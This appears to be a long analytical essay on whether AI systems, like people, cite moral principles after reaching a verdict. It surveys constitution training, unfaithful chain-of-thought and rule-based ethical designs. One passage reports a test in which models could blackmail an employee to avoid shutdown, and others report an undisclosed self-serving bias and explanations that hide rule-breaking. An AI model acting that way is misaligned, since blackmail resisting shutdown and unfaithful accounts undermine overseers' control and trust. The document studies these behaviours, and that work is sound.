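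Almost everyone who saw the Ned and Oscar cases in one session gave them the same verdict, so Hauser and colleagues had to contact people again about 20 weeks later. They ended up with only 23 usable explanations, three of which were adequate.

The number of discarded explanations makes the 70% figure uncertain. Some explanations were discarded for assuming that a man's body cannot stop a train. Someone who really believed this had a good reason to condemn the shove and to accept turning the train, and the belief may well have produced her verdicts. Royzman and colleagues raised the same problem about the story of Julie and Mark. It affects the comparison between Ned and Oscar less, because both men throw a switch, but 23 explanations are too few for a reliable percentage.

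### When a rule becomes a habit

People can also follow a principle automatically because they once applied it deliberately. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in a 2003 reply to Haidt that earlier reasoning shapes quick moral intuitions. The philosopher Hanno Sauer has since defended a similar view and calls such reactions "educated intuitions".

Suppose a student nurse learns to apply a rule about breaking confidences by asking how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether she could prevent it in some other way. Ten years later she knows at once what to do. When a colleague asks why she told a patient's daughter that he was refusing treatment, she says he was in serious danger. She didn't consult the rule that morning, but her practice with it is why she now reacts to danger as she does. If she was also reacting to the danger this time, her answer is accurate.

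But habits can change over time. If the relatives who asked twice on her ward were usually those of the sickest patients, she may have come to react to the asking rather than to the danger. Her training would still have helped shape her judgment, but "he was in serious danger" would no longer correctly explain why she told this daughter.

McHugh and colleagues favour an account on which people learn to classify acts as wrong through repeated experience. This gives the reply from habit less support. It explains how a judgment can be quick and consistent without any reasoning at the time, but someone who learned the category from other people's reactions may never have applied a principle. In that case, a principle she cites later would not describe even how she learned to make the judgment. Version C is an intermediate case, because its component received only labels, but the people who wrote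 them were applying a rule.

To test the reply from habit in people, researchers would have to follow someone from her first deliberate use of a rule until the rule becomes a habit. The reply is easier to test in a language model, because developers choose the training material and can train the same model twice.

### Training a model on a constitution

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company wants, and says that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. It runs to about 20,000 words (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*).

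Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how such a document can enter the training:

1. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict ordinary text.
2. They train it further on documents that a language model has written about the constitution, and on stories in which AIs behave as the constitution asks.
3. They train it to imitate example conversations in which the assistant's answers reflect the constitution.
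4. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

All of this changes the numbers inside the network. The finished model can then answer without reading the constitution, much as version C's component decides without reading the harm rule. Some other models do reason over a written policy before they answer.

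Kutasov and colleagues measured the effects with fictional dilemmas in which the model acts on its own. In one, a model with access to a company's e-mail discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three such dilemmas.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, for instance to think carefully about honesty and established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Any effect the instructions had on the trained model therefore came through the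 example answers.

Another set of examples did even better, although it was much less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on them reduced the rate to about 1%. Training on situations close to the test used 28 times as much text to reach a similar rate.

The way the researchers wrote the advice suggests that the constitution mattered. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model took the harmful option 19% of the time. But the rewriting may also have made the answers more careful in general, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the principles' content from the effect of the extra revision.

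*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the content better. Before the usual training on example behaviour, the researchers trained models on documents discussing a specification, a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Two models that then had identical training on examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had learned about. The examples evidently fitted more than one set of values, and the documents influenced which set a model learned. This is good evidence that a written principle can shape a learned component.

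### How far the training carries over

A model might also memorise its constitution without changing its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to do better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, which counts against pure memorisation. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think?", and this difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model's description of Claude's principles is therefore an unreliable guide to the views it gives as its own.

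The results on transfer are mixed too. Training on advice improved the model's behaviour in dilemmas where it had to act, as well as its results on a broader automated audit. Training on situations close to the test reduced harmful choices in the test but didn't improve behaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard this second kind of training as risky, since developers lose a way of detecting bad behaviour without removing much of it. They also warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

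Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic seven months later, in December. Lindsey, who works on understanding the insides of Anthropic's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found that some training carries over well and some doesn't. But developers can't assume that a principle trained in one kind of case will guide a model in another.

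Constitution training also teaches models how to explain themselves. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a model gives the user, and their best examples contained both good conduct and good explanations. A model could learn the two separately, and might then cite honesty fluently in a situation where its training in honest conduct had not carried over.

### From the training to the case at hand

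Developers who defend a cited principle on these grounds have to show that the principle shaped the learned component and that the component follows it in the case at hand. Without evidence that the principle shaped the component, they have shown only that the component's behaviour fits the principle in the cases they tried. If they show only that it shaped the component, they have described how they built the system but haven't answered the patient's question of why it told his daughter.

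Version C shows how the first can hold without the second. Its developers used the harm rule to write every label, so a different rule would have produced a different component. But if the component learned to respond to the nurse's flag, it will disclose the secrets of a patient at 0.3 whose flag is out of date. "Prevent serious harm" would then accurately describe the labels but not the disclosure.

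A component may also follow a principle only in some settings. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A principle against sabotaging medical research applies regardless of the saboteur's name. If Anyone Builds It's *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* makes the broader guess that "a giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drove the models of mid-2025. The newer evidence of transfer suggests that training can produce something more orderly, though the effect of the name shows why someone might have made that guess.

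Another influence may also distort an answer that a principle otherwise governs. Qureshi describes a finding by the AI researcher Owain Evans, who asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document's ideals, but a user who received only one of these estimates couldn't tell that it fell short.

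Like Cushman and colleagues, Evans changed one fact and kept the rest the same. An engineer can do this with version C by varying the risk or the number of times the daughter asks.

She has to do this for cases like the patient's, because a high overall pass rate can hide a group of cases in which the printed reason often fails. Suppose she re-runs 1,000 of version C's disclosures with the chance of harm reduced to 0.3. In 970 of them the assistant now keeps quiet, so "prevent serious harm" was a fair account of those disclosures. In the other 30 it still discloses, and in all 30 a relative had asked twice. The printed reason therefore passes the test 97% of the time. But if relatives asked twice in only 60 of the 1,000 cases, it passes only half the time in that group, which includes the man whose daughter asked twice.

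## How AI systems come to cite a principle after the verdict

The research on people suggests an argument about machines:

1. People often reach a moral verdict quickly and then find a principle that fits it.
2. They do this because a fast process produces the verdict, a separate process produces the words, and other people reward reasons that sound acceptable.
3. Hybrid ethical systems have the same three features.
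4. So hybrid ethical systems probably also find principles to fit verdicts they have already reached.

Premise 1 is true of some decisions, mainly those with a cause that people would never think to mention. Premise 2 is partly a guess, since the experiments mostly showed that people gave wrong reasons without showing why. Premise 3 is about machines, which engineers can examine directly.

### Where the comparison holds

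A learned component resembles a quick intuition because it turns the facts of a case into a verdict without listing considerations for and against. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the parts of 14 fairly small language models that contribute to moral verdicts. The researchers removed parts of each model to see what changed. All 14 models used one shared pathway for every good-or-bad judgment in the tests, moral or not. Removing the information about the moral standard lowered the moral verdict only a little. This resembles the sudden feeling of approval or disapproval that Haidt describes, though it doesn't show which principle, if any, the verdict follows.

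Version B of the home-care assistant also uses one program to decide and another, the rule layer, to produce the words. The comparison fits a language model less closely, because one network writes both the verdict and the reason, though it may have learned to do each from different examples.

Training also pushes AI systems toward explanations that sound acceptable. Developers commonly train language models on ratings of their answers, and a rater can judge whether an explanation sounds decent much more easily than whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

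A program has no obvious self-image to protect, whereas Dana wanted to think of herself as fair when she kept the newspaper seller's money. Language models can still behave as if attached to their own answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer. This bias largely disappeared when the researchers told the model the answer came from a different model. This need not involve pride, since a model could pick up the habit from human writing.

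### What engineers can find out

Psychologists rarely know whether a person made a decision before looking for reasons. An engineer can read version B's code and see that the search for a principle starts after the component has chosen to disclose. The engineer can also rerun the case with one fact changed, which is harder to do with a person, who would remember the first run.

Researchers can control exactly what is in a model's transcript, which allows experiments that would be impossible with people. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options. They knew it had made no choice because every run had the same transcript and so left the model in the same state. Its later answers were spread across the ten options. Once it had named an option, it gave a reason for that option, although the transcript contained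 none. When the researchers instead put a secret choice and a reason for it into the transcript beforehand, the model correctly reported that reason.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a version of the choice blindness experiment on 15 language models. Each model compared two chatbot replies, picked the better one and said why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had picked the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first described one reply as "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu told it that it had preferred that reply, it called the reply "focused, clear, and relevant".

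Most of the models did far better than the 50 people Wu gave a similar task, who missed 91% of the swaps. But the models could still read their own first answer, while the people saw only the swapped reply. When Wu had the models give their first choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also got significantly worse, though six still caught nearly every swap. Some models had apparently been checking Wu's statement against the reasons they had written. The task was to judge chatbot replies, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral verdicts.

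Knowing the order of the steps also helps less than one might expect, because even when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many do, the answer might already be settled. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The correct answers are no and yes, because the river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina.

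Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, and to the second in 126 of 200. In one answer to the first question, it reasoned correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. In an answer to the second, it instead reasoned that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as "implicit post-hoc rationalization" only if the model was much more accurate on one than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. They also found that the bias was partly present in the models' internal states before any reasoning began.

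The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established whether the models choose an answer before reasoning. Reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which may then produce the answer. The questions were also factual rather than moral, and the rates were low for most models. Still, reasoning written before an answer doesn't always determine it.

The comparison with people is therefore a reason to check a machine's explanations of its decisions. Anyone with access to the machine can improve on this comparison by finding out how it produces those explanations.

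### Giving the verdict to a separate explainer

The simplest verdict-first design works in four steps:

1. The learned component receives the facts of the case and chooses an action.
2. A separate explainer receives the facts and the chosen action.
3. The explainer writes or looks up a reason that suits them.
4. The system prints that reason beside the action.

The network that Ehsan and colleagues built for Frogger worked this way, and they openly called its output rationalization. They asked 53 adults to imagine being trapped in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. One participant said the rationalizing robot's remarks let people "get into" its mind, and another said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot." But the network had no information about how the agent chose its moves.

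*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) describes a later version, whose input included the frog's position, the move it had just made and the number of lives left. The researchers varied the input to produce different styles of explanation, so a designer could change the reasons people heard without changing how the agent played.

In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the same design to moral principles. They collected 38,000 exchanges in which a chatbot replied to a question, and paid people to write "rules of thumb" about the replies, such as "Breaking the law is wrong." They then trained language models to write such a rule from a question and the chatbot's finished reply. People rated the best models' rules about 4.0 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as rules written by people. But even the best model wrote an irrelevant rule nearly 28%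 of the time.

Ziems and colleagues also tried looking up a rule instead of writing one. A program converted each exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the most similar exchange in the training data, and reused a rule that someone had written for it. These rules scored 3.65 for relevance, compared with 2.37 for rules picked at random. A search like this always returns a rule, however different the closest stored exchange is, unless the designer sets a minimum similarity.

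Ziems and colleagues present these rules as ways people might judge a reply, not as the chatbot's own reasons, so the rules are not yet post hoc rationalizations. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) put 50,000 moral questions to 11 language models and had a rule of thumb generated for each finished answer. Unlike Ziems and colleagues, they described these as the rules the models "followed".

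That description isn't justified. The rule came from the question and the answer alone, so a model that answered by tossing a coin would have received the same kind of rule. Bonagiri and colleagues mainly wanted to measure whether models answer reworded questions consistently. The rules may be good enough for that, but in Quine's terms, each is only a rule that the answer fits.

### Imitating human explanations

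Even a system without a separate explainer can misdescribe what it did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

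This is the method children learn at school, and the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add differently, as training adjusted the network to predict correct answers. If so, when the model described its own method, it was only describing how people add.

The model would presumably describe the same method for almost any sum, so it is less like Dana, who picked the wet newspapers to suit the occasion, than like someone who says "fair's fair" about everything. The request was also ambiguous in the same way as the one in the Swedish park. If the model was being asked to show why 36 and 59 make 95, carrying the 1 is a good answer. The finding concerns one simple task in a model from 2024, and the tracing method captures only part of what happens inside a network,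 but it does show that a model can fluently describe a correct method that didn't produce its answer.

Moral explanations probably raise the same difficulty. People have written many justifications of their moral verdicts, and some were rationalizations. A model trained to imitate this writing learns which principles people cite for which verdicts, whether or not the principles guided those verdicts.

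Developers sometimes add training material in which the reasoning was written after the conclusion was known. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines a technique in which a model receives a question and its answer, then writes a chain of reasoning between them. The visible answer influenced the reasoning, and trying to prevent this by having the model suppress the answer as it wrote made the influence stronger. A second model trained on such texts may learn to write reasoning that serves a fixed conclusion. But it won't necessarily rationalize when given a new question, because it isn't shown the answer and its reasoning can affect the answer it reaches.

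### Keeping the explanations people like

Suppose version B drafts 16 explanations of why it told the daughter about the refusals. The reason in one draft is "she asked twice", and the reasons in the others are harm, honesty or family ties. If people rate the drafts and the assistant prints the highest-rated one, the only true explanation probably won't be chosen. Nobody has to intend to deceive for this to happen, because the raters are only picking the reason that sounds best.

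Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured this effect with a small Llama model. They gave it algebra problems along with a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. It evidently used them anyway, because its accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher when the book contained the solution. The share of explanations that mentioned using the book rose by less than two points.

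The researchers then generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people would prefer. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model received only the text, so it could penalize breaking the rule only when the response mentioned it.

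In another task, closer to ethics, the model had to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, and the researchers told it not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. Picking the best of 16 responses raised the rate of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The rate at which explanations acknowledged the occupation also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%, so selection didn't simply increase concealment. In both tasks, though, most explanations left out the information the researchers had told the model not to use.

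These tasks were artificial, and a program stood in for human raters, but some evidence suggests that people would do no better. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model's moral reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with its verdict than on whether they had spotted an error in the reasoning. They were also worse at noticing omissions than at noticing contradictions or invented facts. The error in Version B's explanation is an omission, since the risk of harm is real but the log leaves out that the daughter asked twice.

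### How a long list of rules supplies a reason

A system that searches for a fitting principle will succeed more often if it has more principles to search. Suppose a rule layer has *k* rules, and each can be read as supporting a given verdict with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none can be read that way is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one can is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

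| Number of rules | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |

If each rule independently has only a 30% chance of being usable to defend the verdict, a list of ten rules will still contain at least one usable rule 97% of the time.

An AI can usually defend the opposite verdict from the same list too. Suppose each rule favours telling the daughter with probability 0.3, favours keeping quiet with probability 0.3, and otherwise has no bearing on the case. With ten rules, there is a 94% chance that at least one rule favours each verdict. With two rules, the chance is 18%.

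In an example from Ziems and colleagues, a chatbot is asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally. It replies that it does, to relax, and that this helps its anxiety. The reply breaks rules against using harmful substances and breaking the law, but it agrees with rules that trying recreational drugs is okay and that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. A system with these four rules could cite two of them to justify this reply and the other two to justify the opposite reply.

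A reader learns very little from a citation that the system could have produced for either verdict. Suppose an engineer believes that half of version B's disclosures are justified. Assume the rule layer always finds a principle for the justified ones, and finds one for the unjustified ones with the probabilities in the table for *p* = 0.3. If the list has two rules, seeing a principle printed under a disclosure raises the chance that it is justified from 50% to 66%. If the list has ten rules, the chance rises only to 51%. She could conclude from a log entry reading "no principle found" that a disclosure was unjustified, but with ten rules she would see that entry for only about 3% of the unjustified disclosures.

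The calculation depends on the rules being independent, and real moral rules rarely are. "Prevent harm", "protect his health" and "act in his best interests" tend to fit the same cases. If ten rules formed two independent groups of five, and the rules within each group always fit the same cases, the chance of finding a rule that fits would be 51%, the same as for two independent rules.

Rules can also cover different cases, which makes it more likely that at least one will fit than the formula implies. A designer might write one rule that relatives should hear about a danger and another that they should hear reassuring news. These rules never apply to the same case, so if each fits 30% of cases, one or the other fits 60%, rather than the 51% the formula gives.

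*p* also varies with the rule and the case. "Treat people with respect" can be read to support almost anything, so one such rule may be enough to defend every verdict. Version A's rule has an exact threshold, which leaves nothing to interpret. *p* will be highest for both verdicts in hard cases, where there are serious considerations on each side and people most want to know the real reason. None of this shows that a particular system rationalizes, since a rule-first design can also have a long list of rules.

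### Evidence from moral questions

Little of the evidence so far comes from AI systems making moral judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged who was at fault and explained their verdicts. The researchers then changed the posts or the instructions slightly and checked whether the verdicts changed.

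In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models at first said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 said he should have respected her autonomy.

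He had interfered with her autonomy just as much in the original post. The principle may be a good reason to blame him, but it doesn't explain why the verdict changed. His new sentence could count as evidence of a worse attitude, and a model might reasonably respond to that, but then the explanation should have mentioned it. The researchers chose this post to illustrate how fragile verdicts can be, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

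The study also tested whether verdicts changed when the models, which normally gave a verdict and then an explanation, had to write the explanation first. This changed 22.8% of verdicts, whereas repeating the original instructions changed about 8%. But the models may be sensitive to any change of format, because 22.5% of verdicts also changed when the researchers only moved the same instructions to a different part of the prompt. The result therefore doesn't establish that explanations affect verdicts only when they come first.

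van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations", because their moral vocabulary and confidence shifted along with the instructions. This is weak evidence by itself. If a change of format leads a model to a different verdict for different reasons, an accurate explanation should change as well.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that some models' stated justifications didn't match their choices. Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 responses, asking the models to answer directly, to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher. The mismatch appeared under all three instructions. It was largest in mid-sized models and smallest in large models trained specifically to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

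Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They count it as evidence for "moral ventriloquism", their wider hypothesis that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, because training rewards answers that mention rights, dignity and harm. They also report that a model tuned for writing code had a sparser moral vocabulary, which they take as further support. The models' justifications scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, from stealing food to breaking a promise, while people's scores tend to vary, and they conclude from this that the models weren't reasoning about the dilemmas. That goes too far, since someone who sincerely applied universal principles would also score at the same high stage each time.

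Kasat and colleagues concede that their argument may be partly circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, so a high score may reflect little more than that resemblance. The graders were also language models with similar training, and the researchers didn't check their grading against that of humans. They describe their conclusion about training as a correlation, not a proven cause.

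A more direct test would compare what a model says is right with what it does, without using Kohlberg's stages. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), researchers asked models which option a character called Dana should choose in a scenario, and why, and recorded which option each model took when it had to act. They counted a gap whenever a model judged an acceptable option to be right but then took one that violated a norm. Some models acted on their own judgment and others didn't, a difference the paper attributes to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

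A gap of this kind shows that a model's stated judgment and reasons didn't control what it did. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. A model that tells Dana to prevent serious harm and then discloses the patient's refusals itself might still have disclosed them because the daughter asked twice.

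## Designs in which the principle can change the decision

According to Premise 1 of the objection, the learned component settles the verdict without the principle. Designers can make this false in at least four ways. They can compute the verdict from a principle, let a rule veto what a learned component proposes, solve for the verdict using learned judgments and written rules together, or have a language model reason over a written policy before it answers. In all four designs the principle can affect the decision, but rationalization can still occur in other ways.

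### Computing the verdict first and finding the reasons later

Version A of the home-care assistant computes its verdict from a rule, which is to disclose the refusals if the estimated chance of serious harm is at least 0.6.

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that computes verdicts from several principles. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, describes how it then finds reasons for those verdicts. A person first specifies which actions are available, what each would cause, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each outcome is. The paper's example uses no training data, but a learned component could supply some of this information.

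HERA then checks the description against a principle written as a logical formula. Its do-no-harm principle permits an action only if, for every consequence *c*:

Bad(*c*) → not Causes(action, *c*)

In words, an action must not cause a bad consequence. An action causes a consequence if the consequence happens and would not have happened without the action. In the example, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends the trolley towards someone else. Pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the second person's death. Doing nothing is permissible because HERA treats refraining as causing nothing.

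Only after reaching this verdict does HERA look for reasons, and it distinguishes three kinds:

- A **sufficient reason** is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, whatever else is true.
- A **necessary reason** is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different.
- A **necessary part of a sufficient reason** is a necessary reason that also appears within a sufficient reason. It need not guarantee the verdict by itself, but it usually gives a short answer.

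Suppose version A's rule is to disclose if the chance of harm is at least 0.6 and the person asking is a registered carer or a legal guardian. The daughter is a registered carer but not a guardian. The sufficient reason for telling her is that the chance of harm is at least 0.6 and she is a registered carer. The two necessary reasons are that the chance of harm is at least 0.6 and that she is a carer or a guardian. Only the harm condition is both necessary and part of the sufficient reason, so the assistant prints "prevent serious harm".

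Like version B, this assistant searches for a reason after it has decided. HERA's report is still not a post hoc rationalization, because the assistant searches the formula that produced the decision, whereas version B searches a list that had no effect on its decision.

The method also handles overdetermination fairly well. If version A has a separate rule to disclose to anyone with legal authority, and both rules apply, each is a sufficient reason. The only necessary reason is that at least one of them applies, and this is not part of either sufficient reason. Lindner and Möllney therefore advise designers to be ready to use the other two kinds of reason. The necessary reason would help the patient most, since he could learn from it that lowering his risk won't be enough to keep his secret.

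The search can be slow, however. Explaining a simple do-no-harm verdict is very fast, but explaining one based on the doctrine of the double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The assistant could give its verdict at once and explain it later, as long as it saved the formula and facts it used.

### Leaving only the facts to learning

Version A limits what its learned component does. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) defend this limit in *Taking Principles Seriously*, arguing that no collection of facts about how people behave can establish how they ought to behave. A machine trained on biased decisions will learn the bias. In their design, principles come from ethical theory, and learning is used only to determine whether certain factual statements are true.

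The machine starts with an action plan, which states an action and the reasons for it. A principle then yields a "test proposition", a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. For the generalization principle, the test is:

◇ₐ P [∀*x* (C(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*)]

C stands for the reasons and A for the action. ◇ₐ means that agent *a* can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while *a* still has the reasons and acts on them.

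For example, suppose someone plans to steal a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. Similarly, an ambulance crew might use its siren on every trip to travel faster. A learned component can help predict whether other drivers would still give way if all crews did this.

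In version B, the plan would be "if a patient has confided something and a relative asks about it twice, tell the relative". It passes the test only if patients would still confide in assistants when all assistants did this. If a learned component predicts that most patients would stop, the plan fails, because there would soon be nothing to tell. A plan to disclose only in serious danger might pass. But Kim and colleagues also forbid interfering with another person's ethical plans without informed consent, and the patient plans to keep his refusals private. The installer might therefore need the patient's agreement on the first day.

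An action plan shows version B's real reason if the plan contains the reason the machine acts on. It may not, because Kim and colleagues define reasons as considerations an agent takes to justify a choice, not as psychological causes. A company could submit a respectable plan that cites serious harm while its assistant responded to the second request. Kim and colleagues avoid this by requiring the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to consist of rules, so that the stated conditions trigger the action. They also suggest deriving rules that approximate a trained system and perhaps evaluating those. That would bring the problem back, because someone would have chosen the rules to fit the system's verdicts.

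### Learning the principle from earlier cases

A designer may not know in advance how to balance two duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from cases that ethicists agree on. Anderson and Anderson's medication-reminder robot used a principle learned in a similar way.

One of GenEth's examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicists say the car should not take over when the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, but should when the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. GenEth records how much better or worse one action is than the other on each duty, such as staying in lane or respecting the driver's autonomy. It starts with a principle that fits every comparison, then tightens it until it fits all the ethicists' verdicts and none of their opposites.

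After four cases, GenEth preferred one action to another if any of these held:

- It was at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
- It was at least 1 point better at preventing a collision.
- It was no more than 1 point worse at staying in lane and at respecting autonomy, and no more than 3 points worse at preventing imminent harm.

People can read this principle before the car uses it. When the car acts, a program can identify the clause that selected the action and the ethicists' cases that the clause came from. The principle came from earlier verdicts, but it is fixed before a new case arrives, so the machine doesn't choose it to fit its decision.

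The ethicists might still have been rationalizing. GenEth reports a contradiction if they give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same features. Suppose they would keep one low-risk patient's secret but reveal another's to the patient's daughter because she asked twice. They could withdraw one verdict or openly enter "relative asked twice" as a relevant feature. But they could also enter "closeness of the family", which sounds like a better reason and happens to differ between the two cases.

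In this way, exceptions added after a verdict can turn a rule into a record of whatever people wanted. A good exception should also predict the ethicists' verdicts on cases they haven't yet seen, such as a close family in which the daughter asks once. If they have to add another exception for each new case, the principle only describes their decisions.

Kim and colleagues think even expert verdicts are an unsafe source of principles, citing the experiments in which the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* objects that when a machine learns how to rank duties, the ranking may contain prejudices and nobody knows the parameters behind it. Prejudice is a concern for GenEth too, but hidden parameters mostly aren't, because GenEth's principle is a short list of written conditions.

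The same paper proposes making decisions with explicit rules from several moral theories and using machine learning only to supply the quantities those rules need. This addresses disagreement between theories, but it requires a choice between rules. Suppose keeping quiet has a 0.1 chance of causing a harm scored at −10, while telling the daughter prevents the harm but breaks a confidence, scored at −3. Keeping quiet has an expected value of −1, so it is the better action under a rule that maximizes expected value. Telling her is better under the maximin rule, which favors the action with the least bad worst outcome, because −3 is better than −10. If the system may choose between these rules after it has a verdict, it can justify either verdict.

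### When the estimate leans towards an answer

Even if the rule in version A is exact and fixed in advance, the verdict may still depend on the daughter's persistence, because her persistence can bias the estimate before the rule is applied. Suppose the estimated chance of harm to the patient is 0.55 when the daughter asks once and 0.65 when she asks twice. The threshold is 0.6, so the assistant discloses after the second request, and HERA's method correctly reports that the estimate exceeded the threshold.

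Developers could cause this without meaning to. If they adjust the component whenever relatives complain that it withheld something, it may learn that high estimates prevent complaints from persistent relatives. It would then learn which verdict people want and give the estimate that leads to it.

But a higher estimate may be justified. The daughter may have asked twice because her father sounded confused on the telephone, in which case her persistence is evidence of danger. To check, an engineer could have nurses reassess a sample of patients without knowing how often the relatives asked. If the nurses also find more danger where relatives asked twice, the component has learned something useful, but if they find no difference, it is responding to pressure.

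The engineer could instead hide the number of requests from the component, or have it make its estimate before any relatives call. Either change would protect the patient from this influence, but it might also remove a real warning sign.

### Letting a rule veto a learned proposal

In a veto design, the learned component proposes an action and a rule can stop it. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" applies this idea to autonomous weapons and is meant to block attacks that the rules forbid. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), those rules come mainly from the international laws of war.

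Version D of the home-care assistant adds a veto to version B. Its learned component still proposes disclosure whenever a relative asks twice, but a rule blocks any disclosure when the chance of serious harm is below 0.6.

Suppose relatives ask about 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are at or above the threshold. At every level of risk, a quarter of the relatives ask twice. The table shows what version D does.

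| | Relative asks once | Relative asks twice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm below 0.6 | Keeps quiet about 450 patients | Proposes 150 disclosures, and the rule blocks them |
| Chance of harm at least 0.6 | Keeps quiet about 300 patients | Makes 100 disclosures |

The rule changes 150 verdicts, so premise 1 is false of this system as a whole. When the system blocks a disclosure and prints "the risk was too low", the explanation is correct, because at a higher risk the disclosure would have gone ahead.

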